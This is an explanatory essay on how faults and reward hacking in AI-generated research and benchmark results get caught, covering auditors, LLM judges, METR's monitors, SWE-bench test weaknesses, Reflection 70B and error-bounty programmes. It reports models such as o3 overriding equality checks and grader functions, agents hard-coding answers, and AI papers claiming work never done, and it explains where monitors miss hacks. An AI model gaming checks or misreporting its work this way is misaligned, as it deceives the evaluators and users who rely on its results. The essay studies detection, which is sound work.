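The clearest fault was selection by test score. Both systems compare several experiments and carry the best one forward. They should choose by validation score and look at the test score only at the end. The researchers took sets of five experiments and reversed their test scores but left the training and validation scores unchanged, which should have made no difference to the choice. Agent Laboratory picked the experiment with the best training and validation scores 78.5% of the time before the reversal and 43.5% after it. For The AI Scientist-v2, the rate fell from 82% to 31.5%, and in 49% of trials after the reversal it picked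 the experiment that had done worst in training and best on the test.

Luo and colleagues then measured how well an auditor could detect these faults. For each kind they collected 200 AI-written projects, half with the fault and half without, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The auditor was a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. It received either the paper alone or the paper with the system's logs and code:

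| Fault | Correct judgments, paper alone | Correct judgments, paper with logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Poor choice of benchmark | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Misuse of measures | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Selection by test score | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| All four | 51.4% | 74.0% |

With only the paper, the auditor did no better than chance, partly because of the study's design. Leakage and misuse of measures were rare in the real projects, so the researchers inserted them by hand. For leakage, they describe changing the code and logs but not the paper. If the papers stayed the same, no reader could have found the leakage in them. That is a fair model of a fault that the authors don't know about, but it doesn't test how well anyone can find faults by reading a paper. The faults that occurred naturally are better evidence of that, and the auditor did only slightly better than chance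 on them.

Human reviewers might have done better or worse than Gemini. The experiment also supplied logs and code together, so it does not show how much each contributed.

Even with everything available, the auditor missed 22% of the faults and raised a false alarm on 30% of the sound projects. If 100 of 1,000 papers had a fault, it would correctly flag about 78 of them and wrongly flag 270 sound ones. Somebody would have to check every warning, and fewer than a quarter would be right.

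### Reviewers who had answered the question themselves

Kirgis and colleagues gave an AI agent, Claude Opus 4.8, the research questions of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions, with six days and $3,000 of model credits for each. One question was about the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when the data given to a model for tables no longer resembles the data it was built for. An author from each original study, who knew the subject as well as anyone could, then graded the agent's paper as a conference reviewer would. Both rejected the paper they graded, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, and were confident in their judgment.

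They objected that, in the study of personas, the agent seemed to have hand-picked the traits it tested, and that one of its measures may have been circular. In the other study, the agent had tried a few signals from inside the model without success and concluded that no such signal could work. The author called this a "proof by example" fallacy. A second run of that question with GPT-5.6 Sol had many of the same weaknesses.

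These reviewers knew an AI had written the papers and had already chosen their own approach, so they may have been stricter than usual. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge this and say that some of the core team doubt that AI will soon improve itself without limit. They published the reviews so others can judge. However, no anonymous reviewers graded the same two papers, so the experiment can't show that ordinary reviewers would have accepted them.

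The study also doesn't show that such experts would catch a gamed result. The team read the agents' logs and code and found no significant reward hacking. The agents tended to abandon attractive claims when the data did not support them. So the experts were judging weak arguments visible on the page, the task best suited to peer review.

### What peer review is for

Peer reviewers are meant to judge a written argument by asking whether the question matters, whether the method could answer it and whether the conclusions follow. NeurIPS asks its reviewers to examine a paper's core arguments but, as Kirgis and colleagues point out, not to verify every line. Auditing the experiment is a different job and requires different material, so on this view it is unfair to blame reviewers for missing a bug in a harness.

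Some evidence suggests that review improves the written account. Purcell and Davidoff, in the 1997 abstracts, compared seven medical articles with the submitted manuscripts and counted 206 substantive changes. Nearly half supplied missing information, often about the limits of the study, and only 7% corrected something inaccurate. The sample was tiny, and some of the changes came from editors.

Reviewers' successes are also hard to see. A paper rejected because a reviewer noticed leakage never becomes a famous case. The public usually doesn't learn of the fault, because NeurIPS publishes the reviews of a rejected paper only if its authors agree. They can submit the paper unchanged to another conference, where new reviewers have to find the fault themselves.

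Reviewers can be excused for missing faults hidden in code or data, but several of the earlier faults were visible in the written material. The DeWave paper disclosed its teacher forcing, the gzip paper's appendix described the tie rule (according to Jiang), and the A-Lab's supplement showed the diffraction patterns. A reviewer with the right specialist knowledge and enough time could have objected to all three.

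### Checklists, code and artefact review

Simple changes to the review process have achieved little. In Godlee's experiment, reviewers found no more errors when they had to sign their reports or when they did not know who had written the paper. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* mentions a trial in which an additional review based on reporting guidelines may have improved papers slightly. In 2021, NeurIPS introduced a checklist with questions for authors about reproducibility and other topics. The consistency experiment, run the same year, did not test the checklist.

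Asking authors for code gives reviewers something to check, but somebody still has to read it. Wang and Ji's code for brain recordings was public, yet more than two years passed before its fault became known. Luo and colleagues therefore want journals and conferences to also require and audit the complete logs of AI-generated research. An automated system can easily supply these logs because it can record every step. Human researchers rarely keep a comparable record of the experiments they abandoned, so the same rule would reveal less about selective reporting in their papers.

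Some computer-science conferences also use artefact review, in which a separate committee runs the submitted code and checks that it produces the reported results. This can catch invented numbers, missing files and undocumented settings. But a faithful rerun also repeats any exploit in the code, such as the gzip paper's tie rule, and so produces the same score.

To expose such faults, a committee would have to guess which change to the experiment to try, and then make that change, as Jo and colleagues did with their noise test. Conferences could at least limit this work to papers they intend to accept. At NeurIPS in 2021, that would have meant checking 2,334 papers instead of 9,122.

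## What automated checks catch and what they miss

A program can run extra tests, compare files and read logs much faster than a reviewer can, so benchmark teams can automatically check every submission, including those nobody suspects. How much these checks catch depends on what the program compares and whether its makers thought of the exploit.

### Four kinds of check

| Check | What it compares | What it can reveal | What it usually misses |
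|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out tests | Results on tests the system could see and on tests it could not | Answers written into the code or read from the visible tests | A correct answer copied from elsewhere |
| Edit detection | The test files before and after the run | Altered or deleted tests | Interference with the grader in memory |
| LLM judge | Code or a trajectory with a description of cheating | Tricks that appear in the material and fit the description | Memorised answers, and tricks the description leaves out |
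| Statistical alarm | A score with a limit or an expected value | Impossible or extreme scores | Inflation within the normal range |

Checks for edited test files can miss two tricks that o3 used in METR's tests, because neither requires changing a test file. In one run, o3 redefined PyTorch's test for equality so that any comparison with the right answer came out as a match. In another, its program replaced the grader's scoring function with one that always returned a perfect score.

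Copied answers also pass held-out tests. NIST reports three cases in which GPT-5 solved a Cybench hacking challenge with a solution it found online, and one case in which o3 did the same.

Some statistical checks look for numbers that cannot be right. In psychology, a program called statcheck recalculates significance values from the other figures in a paper. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) reports that it found at least one inconsistency in about half of the papers examined. Another test, GRIM, flags averages that are impossible for the number of participants. The same idea works for benchmarks. A single run on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified must give a multiple of 0.2%, so a score of 81.3% would mean that somebody averaged several runs, left out tasks or made a mistake. But a gamed score passes this test, because the harness counted those tasks as solved.

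Other alarms look for scores that are possible but too good. They need an expected score $p$. On $n$ tasks, chance then gives a standard deviation of roughly

$$\sigma=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

IQuest-Coder's corrected score of 76.2% on 500 tasks has a standard deviation of 1.9 percentage points. The inflated score was 5.2 points higher, or 2.7 standard deviations, so an alarm set at three standard deviations would not have gone off. Setting that alarm would also have required knowing the honest score in advance. A physical limit, such as the maximum possible speed of Sakana's matrix kernel, makes a better alarm, but someone who knows the hardware has to calculate it.

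### Detectors compared on coding agents

In *EVILGENIE*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) compared three of these checks on 154 hard programming-contest problems. They gave three commercial agents a folder with the problem, a template, the test script and most of the test cases, all of which the agents could edit. They held back 30% of the test cases, up to ten per problem. A person reviewed every submission that any check flagged.

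On the 145 problems with clear instructions, GPT-5 hard-coded answers once and Claude Sonnet 4 three times. Claude also submitted heuristic solutions to about a fifth of these problems. One of these solutions worked for small inputs but printed 0 for all large ones. The other nine problems had faulty tests. In one, many pairs of numbers were correct, but the grader accepted only (20250126, 1). Agents hard-coded answers far more often on these nine, which is hard to condemn when an honest solution would fail the tests.

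Of the 462 submissions, 14 passed the visible tests but failed a held-out one. Ten of these were hacks or heuristics, and four were honest attempts that were too slow or failed on an unusual case. Three of Claude's heuristics also passed the held-out tests, because those tests were too similar to the visible ones.

Edit detection flagged six submissions, all by Google's Gemini, but none of the flagged changes had inflated a score. In five, Gemini had deleted the test script after passing the tests, apparently to tidy up. In the sixth, it had edited the script, but its solution also passed the original version.

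The LLM judges did best. On the clear problems, GPT-5 as a judge caught all four hacks by GPT-5 and Claude and raised one false alarm. Four hacks are too few to show that it is reliable, since a judge that misses half of all hacks would still catch all four about 6% of the time. (Over all problems, Gabor and colleagues counted 12 hacks, but their error counts for the judges add up only if there were 11.) Apart from spot checks, nobody reviewed the submissions that every detector had passed, so a hack that all of them missed would count as honest.

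On the faulty problems, GPT-5 missed two hacks and raised two false alarms. In both misses, the code was written to match the wrong answer in an incorrect test case. The judges saw the problem and the code but not the tests, so the hack looked like an honest mistake. Gabor and colleagues had not anticipated this when they wrote the judging instructions.

Contest problems are short and self-contained, which probably makes judging easier. Gabor and colleagues cite another study in which LLM judges did substantially worse on SWE-bench. They also cite METR's test of a monitor on 789 runs by GPT-5, 18 of which contained reward hacking. The monitor missed 16.7% of the hacks and wrongly flagged 4.6% of the honest runs. A person would therefore have to review about 50 flagged runs to confirm 15 hacks.

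### What METR's alarms missed

In June 2025, METR described how it had caught reward hacking in its own evaluations. Its staff inspected unusually high scores. For tasks with a maximum score, they also had Claude 3.7 Sonnet read the runs and flag suspicious ones. Both methods raised many false alarms, so people made the final decision.

METR compared the two methods on one set of runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both found the same two hacks. The model found two more that the score alarm had missed, and the score alarm found one that the model had missed. Ecologists use such overlaps to estimate how many animals they have not seen. If the methods are independent, the total number of hacks is about

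$$\frac{\text{found by the model}\times\text{found by the score alarm}}{\text{found by both}}=\frac{4\times 3}{2}=6$$

METR had found five, so this suggests about one was left. The estimate is very rough because the numbers are so small. It is also too low if some hacks are hard for both methods to find, such as a subtle one that raises the score only slightly. METR warns that its counts may be significant underestimates.

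The score alarm also misses attempts that fail. When METR's staff read every run on three groups of tasks where they had already found hacks, they found many more, because a lot of the attempts had not raised the score. These failed attempts show that the model tries to cheat, even though they do not produce gamed results.

METR also tested a monitor that reads a model's private reasoning, which developers rarely share. OpenAI ran it on 2,752 of METR's earlier queries to o3 and returned the 15 most suspicious cases and ten others chosen at random. METR confirmed that the flagged cases contained reasoning about reward hacking. But ten random cases are too few to show how much the monitor missed. If 1% of the remaining queries contained hacking, a sample of ten would include none about 90% of the time.

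METR warns that training a model against such a monitor also rewards hacks the monitor can't detect. It cites OpenAI's finding that models trained not to exploit a task sometimes cheated in subtler ways. A low rate of detected cheating is therefore weaker evidence of honesty if the developer has trained the model against a similar monitor.

### Wrong patches that passed SWE-bench's tests

Some systems get undeserved points without cheating because the tests are too weak. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to write additional tests for SWE-bench. Its program ran each new test on both the developers' fix and the agent's patch, and flagged the patch if the results differed. Two of the researchers then decided whether the original tests had been inadequate.

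One task was to fix how a curve-fitting function handled missing data in Seaborn, a Python library for drawing graphs. The original test covered only rows missing both the x and y values. IBM's agent wrote a patch that passed this test but crashed when only the x value was missing.

Yu and colleagues found tests that accept wrong solutions in 23 of the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of the benchmark, and in 26 of the 500 in SWE-bench Verified. Before OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, 93 professional developers had screened it, mainly for unclear instructions and for tests that reject correct solutions.

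The harness also made errors when extracting test names from logs. When an entry ran over two lines, it recorded the comment "Regression for #9362" as a test's name. Yu and colleagues found errors of this kind in the data for more than half of the tasks in both sets. After fixing the parser, they found 64 wrong patches that had passed in Lite and 79 in Verified.

In total, they report 345 wrong patches that had counted as correct. The corrections changed the rank of 41% of the entries on the Lite leaderboard and 24% on the Verified one. Writing the tests cost about $1.60 per task in model fees. But the method uses the developers' fix as the standard, so it can't detect an agent that copied this fix from the project's history.

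A patch that passes better tests can still be unacceptable to the software's maintainers. METR asked four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 AI patches, of which 265 had passed the tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch. As a control, they reviewed 47 human fixes that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68%.

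METR therefore divided every approval rate by 0.68. If the maintainers approve a model's patches on 34% of tasks, for example, its adjusted score is 50%. Even after this adjustment, about half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged, and the adjusted approval rate averaged 24 percentage points below the benchmark score.

Only some of these rejections mean that the benchmark score was wrong. The maintainers rejected some patches just for poor style, and a badly written patch can still fix the bug. Other patches had not solved the problem or had broken something else, which the tests should have caught. The study covers three of the benchmark's 12 projects, and its newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models had only one attempt, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review.

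### An AI judge for AI-written research

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a study from Carnegie Mellon University and other institutions, used GPT-6 Astra as a judge because tests can't assess a whole research paper. Ten scientists, most of them with ties to US national laboratories, supplied 15 unpublished research directions. Nine AI agents each wrote one paper per direction, for a total of 135. The scientists approved a rubric, or list of conditions, for each direction. The judge checked each paper against its rubric four times, using the agent's code and logs as well as the text.

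No paper met all the conditions, and 114 failed the conditions for research integrity. In 90 papers the description did not match the code, in 85 the reported numbers contradicted the evidence, and in 68 the agent claimed work it had not done. (Some papers had more than one of these faults.)

To check the judge, the researchers asked the scientists to comment on papers by three of the agents. They then looked at whether the rubric covered each point the scientists had raised, and whether the judge agreed with it:

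| Subject of the scientists' comments | Points raised | Covered by the rubric | Judge agreed | Agreement on all points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the paper met its goal | 41 | 41 | 41 | 100% |
| Major weaknesses | 133 | 125 | 104 | 78% |
| Scientific quality and impact | 73 | 55 | 35 | 48% |

Lee and colleagues emphasise higher figures for the last two rows, 80% and 69%. These are per-paper averages that exclude points the rubric did not cover.

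The perfect score in the first row is less impressive than it looks because the comparison starts from the scientists' criticisms. A judge that objected to everything would also do well, and nobody counted the judge's unjustified objections. More importantly, the researchers did not ask the scientists about integrity, so the table does not show whether the scientists would have failed the same 114 papers.

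Alfaqeeh and colleagues had a second model, Claude Opus 5.5, judge the integrity of 30 of the papers with the same rubric GPT-6 Astra had used. Opus passed 12 and Astra passed six, and they agreed on 22 of the 30 verdicts. Papers by OpenAI's models also did best under Opus, so favouritism may not explain why Astra gave its own papers the best integrity results in the full study. Nobody settled the disagreements by hand, so it is not clear which judge was more accurate.

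### Real numbers in the wrong place

Alfaqeeh and colleagues also checked individual numbers in the papers. They labelled 256 by hand and found that 53 lacked proper support. Of these, 47 appeared in the agent's files but belonged to another experiment, measure or run, so the agents had rarely invented them. One paper, for example, reported a standard deviation as an average error.

The obvious automated check is to search the agent's files for each reported number, but this accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported numbers. One paper reported a result of 0.1000, which appeared 24 times in the agent's files. The entry that best matched the paper's sentence was a configuration setting.

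The team wrote a program that compares the words around a number in the paper with the labels in the files. It then repeats the search with ten slightly different numbers as decoys, and certifies the original number only if it matches closely enough and matches better than every decoy. Of the 85 results it certified, 78 had proper support. But it certifies only about a quarter of all results, and most of the rest are properly supported too. A language model given the same evidence recognised 95% of the supported results, but it also accepted 19 of the 47 that belonged somewhere else.

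This kind of check catches careless or dishonest reporting, but most gamed results would pass it because they are real outputs of a faulty harness, as the gzip paper's accuracy was.

### Which faults still need a specialist

Automated checks now do fairly well when they can compare the work with a reliable record. For example, they can compare a patch with the developers' fix, a test file with its original, or a paper with its logs. They can also find copied solutions in trajectories when the agent's commands show the copying. These checks don't require a specialist in the paper's subject, but in most of these studies people still had to confirm what the programs flagged.

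The record itself may be wrong or incomplete. In Lee and colleagues' study, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four variants of a method at two settings, but its launch program included them at only one. The agent then wrote a program to check that every experiment had finished, but gave it the launch program's list instead of the original plan. The check reported 41 of 41 runs complete, although four planned runs had never started.

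Nobody had written down the standard needed to detect many of the faults in the earlier cases. A program would have needed data showing that 49.4% was too low for an untrained Qwen model, or that chemists had described a compound decades ago. Specialists can turn some of this knowledge into automatic checks, as they did with the model that predicts disorder in crystals, but even with Lean, people still have to judge the formal statement.

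The rubrics in Lee and colleagues' study also required specialist knowledge. Claude Opus 5 wrote the first drafts of the task descriptions and rubrics, and the scientists made 112 changes. In one draft, Claude wrote that a graph in an earlier paper linked a quantity to larger errors in a model's predictions. A scientist added that this held only if the quantity was part of the model's training objective.

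Even with an approved rubric, the judge had trouble assessing the quality of arguments. It rated one paper highly for its use of earlier research because the paper compared its method with several others. The scientist who had proposed the topic objected that the paper only summarised the earlier work and did not explain how it motivated the new method.

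## Who does the checking, and what it costs them

In the earlier cases, hardly any of the people who supplied this specialist knowledge were employed to do so. Most were hobbyists, students, academics or engineers at companies that build their own AI models. A few organisations, such as METR and Artificial Analysis, evaluate models professionally. In September 2024 hobbyists, a hosting company and a professional evaluator all tested the same claim within days.

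### Reflection 70B

Matt Shumer, chief executive of HyperWrite, a small New York start-up, announced on X that his new language model, Reflection 70B, was "the world's top open-source model". He said he had taken Llama 3.1 70B, which Meta lets anyone download, and trained it to check its own answers before giving them. In an example from The Decoder's *World's best open source model falls short of promised performance*, the model first names Venus as the planet closest to the sun, then corrects its answer to Mercury. The training data came from Glaive, a start-up that generates synthetic text. Shumer disclosed only later that he had invested in Glaive.

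On 7 September, a day or two after the announcement, Artificial Analysis published its own result for Reflection 70B on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. According to VentureBeat's *New open source AI leader Reflection 70B's performance questioned, accused of fraud* (2024), Reflection scored the same as Meta's older Llama 3 70B and significantly lower than Llama 3.1 70B, the model it was supposed to improve on. Shumer replied that something had gone wrong when his team uploaded the files.

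Shumer then gave Artificial Analysis access to a private server, where the company could send questions to a model and read the answers but could not see which model was running. The model did well, though not as well as Shumer had claimed. Artificial Analysis asked why he had published a different version from the one on the server. It later tested a newer upload, which also did much worse than the model on the server, according to a statement that Enigrand reposted in *Third party evaluation on this so-called "LLM"*.

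By then some users alleged that the server was passing their questions to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic, and returning the answers. In *Report*, a thread by gileneo on Hugging Face, one user listed the evidence, which included hidden instructions that people had got the model to reveal and the way it divided text into tokens. Developers divide text differently, so if a user asks a model to repeat a long word but limits the answer to two tokens, the place where the word breaks off can show whose model is answering. People also noticed that the model left out the word "Claude", as if a filter were deleting it. Another user in the thread blamed a faulty connection through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many models, but was told that OpenRouter had only forwarded the requests.

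On 8 September, a user named Shin Megami Boson publicly accused Shumer of fraud. Two days later, Shumer apologised for getting ahead of himself. Glaive's founder, Sahil Chaudhary, who had supplied the scores, admitted he could not reproduce them.

About a month after the launch, Chaudhary published a post-mortem along with the model, the training data and the evaluation code. VentureBeat's *Reflection 70B saga continues as training data provider releases post-mortem report* (2024) summarises it. He had found a bug in the way his code handled responses from an outside service, which had raised the scores on two mathematics tests, MATH and GSM8K. These are the announced scores and his new ones:

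| Benchmark | Announced | Rerun | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 89.9% | 90.94% | +1.0 |
| GPQA (advanced science) | 55.3% | 55.6% | +0.3 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 91% | 89.02% | −2.0 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 79.7% | 70.8% | −8.9 |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 99.2% | 95.22% | −4.0 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 90.13% | 87.63% | −2.5 |

The seemingly modest change on GSM8K means that the model got about six times as many problems wrong as announced. DailyAI's *Is Reflection 70B the most powerful open-source LLM or a scam?* reports that users had found the original score especially suspicious. They had good reason, because some of GSM8K's official answers are wrong, so even a model that solves every problem correctly loses marks.

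Chaudhary said he had reproduced all but two of the scores. Yuchen Jin, whose company Hyperbolic Labs had worked late to host the model, pointed out that at least four had changed. Chaudhary also denied that the server had ever used Claude. He said it ran on Glaive's own computers and he could reproduce some of the strange behaviour users had reported. A Reddit user objected that a month was long enough to train a new model to call itself Claude.

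Outsiders could inspect the files Chaudhary released in October but not the server as it had been in September, so they could not settle the fraud accusation, which remains unproven. By the developers' own account, the mathematics scores were gamed results in the sense used here. A bug is enough to explain them. Outsiders needed only a day or two to show that the published model did not match the claim, but the explanation took a month and came from the person who had produced the wrong scores.

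### Why checking rarely pays

A false result costs everyone who relies on it a little, while one person bears the whole cost of exposing it. Suppose that a bad paper would waste two days of work for each of 500 researchers, and that proving it wrong takes ten days. The check saves the group 1,000 days, but the researcher who does it spends ten days to save two. In general, if $N$ people would each lose $b$ and the check costs $C$, the check is worth doing for the field when

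$$N b > C$$

but it pays for the individual only when $b > C$. So people who check usually have some other motive, such as curiosity, irritation, a reputation to build or a competing product.

The time and money a check will take are also hard to predict. Schaeffer and colleagues say that in their experience, finding a deep flaw and proving that it matters takes much longer than the several weeks a conference reviewer gets. Computing adds to the expense, and Hugging Face warns that for some papers, particularly those about AI agents, most of the cost of a reproduction is access to commercial models and paid search services.

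Damage to reputation is harder to measure in money. The University of Bern's *ERROR* page says that in error detection "there is little to gain and much to lose", both for the critics and for the researchers they criticise.

Claims have become easier to produce. NeurIPS received more than 27,000 submissions in 2025, about three times as many as in 2021, according to Schaeffer and colleagues. OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts in a single day.

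AI also reduces the work of checking. According to Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026*, the company and AlphaXiv, a site for discussing papers, set out in the summer of 2026 to reproduce the major claims of every paper at ICML, another leading machine-learning conference. Volunteers directed coding agents, which reran experiments and recorded their work in public logbooks. Hugging Face offered free GPU time to 750 participants and prizes of GPU time worth $4,000.

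*What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, by Abid, reports that 1,221 people produced 6,816 logbooks on 2,226 papers in 19 days. An automated judge found at least one verified claim in 51% of the papers, and 266 papers (12%) reproduced in full. In 23%, at least one claim was contested or apparently false. Separate teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers.

Volunteers could not have covered so many papers so quickly without AI agents. But a failed reproduction may be the agent's fault rather than the paper's, and where results conflicted, somebody still has to work out which team was right. At ten minutes per logbook, a specialist would need more than 1,100 hours to read them all. The organisers read logbooks themselves before confirming the prizes. So agents save much of the work of running experiments, but far less of the work of interpreting the results.

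### What volunteers miss and get wrong

When nobody organises the checking, catching errors depends a lot on luck. Nature's *Cash for catching scientific errors* describes an example from economics. In 2010 Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff published an influential paper on national debt, which European politicians used to justify spending cuts. Three years later Thomas Herndon, a doctoral student, tried to replicate it for a class assignment and found that a key spreadsheet calculation left out five of the 20 countries it should have included. The error might have gone unnoticed if he had picked another paper. Reinhart and Rogoff admitted the error but stood by their overall conclusion.

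Many of the most capable critics have an interest in the outcome. Datacurve and Cursor sell products that compete with what they audited, Cohere's researchers criticised a leaderboard on which their company competes, and Kahng had helped write one of the programs that Google claimed to beat. Schaeffer and colleagues also have an interest, since they open their case for more refutations with five disputes, and members of their team were among the critics in three of them.

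Such interests are partly why these checks happen at all. A rival has the equipment and skill to do them, and can gain enough from exposing a false claim to justify the work. A critic's motives matter less when readers can repeat the test. Anyone can run the San Diego group's public chip designs, whatever they think of Kahng, but an audit of private runs requires more trust.

Critics also make mistakes. *Ensemble Everything Everywhere* proposed a way to protect image-recognition systems from deliberately misleading pictures. In 2025 a group of researchers published a refutation claiming that the protection did not work, but they later found errors in their own experiments and revised the claim. On social media, an accusation can spread long before anyone has checked it, and people may remember a charge of fraud even after a more ordinary explanation has appeared.

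A critic who is right may still suffer for it. Nature reports that the people with the skills to find errors are often doctoral students or researchers on temporary contracts, who can damage their careers by challenging somebody senior. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, researchers who published a flawed paper can point out that it passed peer review and the informal critique did not, and deny the problem until people lose interest. Junior researchers who can't reproduce a famous laboratory's result may also conclude that they are at fault.

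### How far a correction travels

Even an accepted correction may reach few of the people who read the original claim. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, a well-known paper on why small changes to an image can fool a neural network, drew a published reply titled *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*. Schaeffer and colleagues report that the reply has only 2% as many citations as the paper. Another paper, on Doc2Vec, a method for representing documents as lists of numbers, has nearly 14,000 citations, although one of its two authors has said publicly that the other's results were not reproducible. Readers had to piece this together from comments on different websites until two researchers collected them in 2023.

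Neither number measures how many readers were misled. Most people who cite a paper have no reason to cite a reply to it, and many probably use Doc2Vec because it works for them, whatever the original experiments showed. The 14,000 also includes citations from before the co-author's statement. A better measure would compare citations per year before and after a refutation, and count how many of the later citing papers mention it.

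An error in a formula shows more clearly how a mistake can spread. OpenAI researchers studied a technique in which a language model writes $n$ answers and a program keeps the best. In a 2020 paper, they gave an exact formula for how far this moves the model's output from its normal behaviour:

$$\text{KL divergence} = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The formula gives only an upper limit. If a model always writes the same answer, choosing the best of four changes nothing, so the true value is 0, but the formula gives $\ln 4 - 3/4$, or about 0.64. Other researchers had already used the formula to study what happens when developers optimise a model too hard against an imperfect measure of quality. Schaeffer and colleagues know of nobody who has checked whether the error changes those results.

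### Paying for errors

Volunteers can start immediately without anyone's permission, and authors have no say in who checks their work or what they look for. The Reflection case drew in people who knew about benchmarks, tokens and hosting, a mix of expertise that an editor probably wouldn't have thought to assemble in a weekend. Paid programmes can check papers that nobody is arguing about, but their checkers have less of this freedom.

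One such programme is ERROR, which the psychologist Malte Elson and two colleagues launched in February 2024. It borrows from the bug bounties that software companies pay people for reporting security holes. A reviewer gets up to 1,000 Swiss francs (about $1,150 at the time) to check the code, statistics and citations of a much-cited psychology paper, plus a bonus of up to 2,500 francs, which is larger for more serious errors. The paper's authors receive 250 francs for supplying data and answering questions, and another 250 if the reviewer finds only minor errors or none.

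The University of Bern has given the project 250,000 francs over four years to review a planned 100 papers. That is 2,500 francs per paper, including the payments to authors, so the budget is enough only if most papers don't lead to the largest bonuses.

Progress has been slow. ERROR needs the authors' consent, partly because only they can provide the data, and by August 2024 it had sought consent for 134 papers and received it for 17. Qualified reviewers without ties to the authors were also hard to find. In *The ERROR project*, a post on a statistics blog from about mid-2025, Elson writes that his team had published four complete reviews, one of which found an error affecting a core conclusion. At that rate the project would finish about a dozen reviews in its four years, though a new programme can be expected to speed up.

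Four papers, one with a serious error, are too small a sample to estimate an error rate. The sample is also biased because ERROR needs authors' consent, and authors who suspect a problem are less likely to agree. ERROR's method is therefore much better suited to finding honest mistakes than gamed results, since a developer who has knowingly inflated a score is very unlikely to agree to a paid inspection. Other organised projects can avoid some of this bias by using data that is already public.

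In the first review, Russell Poldrack, a neuroscientist at Stanford, found only minor errors in a 2018 paper by Jan Wessel of the University of Iowa. Wessel then ran his own simulation, which gave a 96% chance that at least one more error remained in his dataset.

Some readers of the blog post feared that researchers would plant errors and share the bounty with a friend. As one of the project's leaders replied, this seems a poor scheme because the paper would first have to become influential and the payment is only a few thousand francs. Reviewers are more likely to exaggerate small errors to earn more, which is presumably why the project's staff decide how serious each error is. In Digital Science's *The TL;DR on… ERROR*, one speaker objects to the term "bounty hunters" because it makes honest mistakes sound like crimes. She also fears that well-funded researchers in rich countries would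 benefit most.

It is still unclear whether such programmes are worth the money, and finding out is one of ERROR's main goals. Elson argues that funders pay twice for an undetected error, once for the faulty study and again for the better one they could have supported instead. *ERЯOR*, a conference abstract by Elson, Hussey and colleagues, adds the cost of later grants that build on the flawed work.

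Larger projects suggest there are many problems to find. Zimmer (2026) reports in the New York Times that the SCORE project reanalysed the data from 143 papers with the original authors' code. About 9% of the results came out completely different, and another 14% were only roughly the same. Elson's team has applied for Swiss funding to extend ERROR to AI research.

### Paying in publications

Academics will also check results if they can publish the work, because publications help them get jobs. The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge has relied on this since Joelle Pineau started it in 2018. Students did much of the early work, and the University of Amsterdam built a course around the challenge. The organisers write in NeurIPS's announcement that the field rewards novelty, so they had to make reproductions count for more. They moved the papers to the journal TMLR in 2023 and held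 a separate conference at Princeton in 2025. The latest step is the official track at NeurIPS.

The reward is a little smaller than it sounds. NeurIPS describes the track as an experiment, and its papers belong to TMLR's proceedings, not the conference's own. Authors also have to present their papers in person in Sydney in December. But a student who reproduces somebody else's result can now get a journal article and a presentation at a leading conference, which was much harder in 2018.

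In 2025 Schaeffer and colleagues proposed a broader "Refutations and Critiques" track. Reviewers would judge each critique on its evidence and on how influential its target was, and the conference would link it to the original paper. The original authors would take part in the review. Schaeffer and colleagues avoided the word "reproducibility" because a result can be reproducible and still mislead. They also wanted the track to accept complaints that a claim is too vague to test. Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher, had objected that the inventors of one privacy method never said what they meant by "private", so nobody could prove them wrong.

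Conferences do sometimes accept important critiques. In 2021 NeurIPS gave an award to a paper that re-examined more than 16 prominent publications on reinforcement learning and found that many of the new algorithms were not the improvements their inventors had claimed. But Schaeffer and colleagues argue that this critique came late, since some of those publications were six years old by then, and that ordinary reviewers are often indifferent to critiques of work they don't care about. One critic had to push back hard against such indifference even at TMLR, which invites reproductions.

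They also take seriously the risk that a new track would attract petty quarrels or publish incorrect refutations. They propose strict standards and possibly several rounds of discussion with the original authors. This should catch some mistakes, but the discussions would also give influence to the people with the strongest reason to block a critique, so the conference would have to limit their role to replying. The track would also do little for obscure papers, because it would favour influential ones.

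The track NeurIPS introduced in 2026 is narrower, because it requires reproducibility to be the central focus. It suits a case like the reasoning baselines, where other researchers got different scores, but fits the gzip paper less well because the problem there was what the numbers meant. The organisers also welcome studies of how far a claim generalises, so a critic could perhaps submit a case like the gzip paper that way.

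### Evaluation as a business

Companies such as Artificial Analysis and Vals AI routinely test new models, including ones that nobody suspects of gaming. They have staff, standard procedures and a reputation that depends on accuracy. But they often need help from the developers they are judging, as Artificial Analysis did when it tested Reflection on Shumer's server.

*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes a more recent difficulty in scoring Claude Fable 5, which declines some requests for safety reasons. An evaluator can count these refusals as failures or let an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer instead. Artificial Analysis tested Fable 5 before its launch and chose the second option. Opus answered about 8% of the tasks in its main index, most of them science questions, so the published score combines the answers of two models. If all tasks counted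 equally, scoring those 8% as failures could have lowered it by up to eight points.

Both choices are defensible, since some readers want to know what Fable 5 can do by itself and others want to know what a customer would get. Early access, which lets an evaluator publish on launch day when most people are paying attention, is more delicate. The developer decides who receives it, so a company that depends on it has a reason to stay on good terms with the developer. Anthropic did not release Claude Mythos 5 to the public, so independent companies could not test it.
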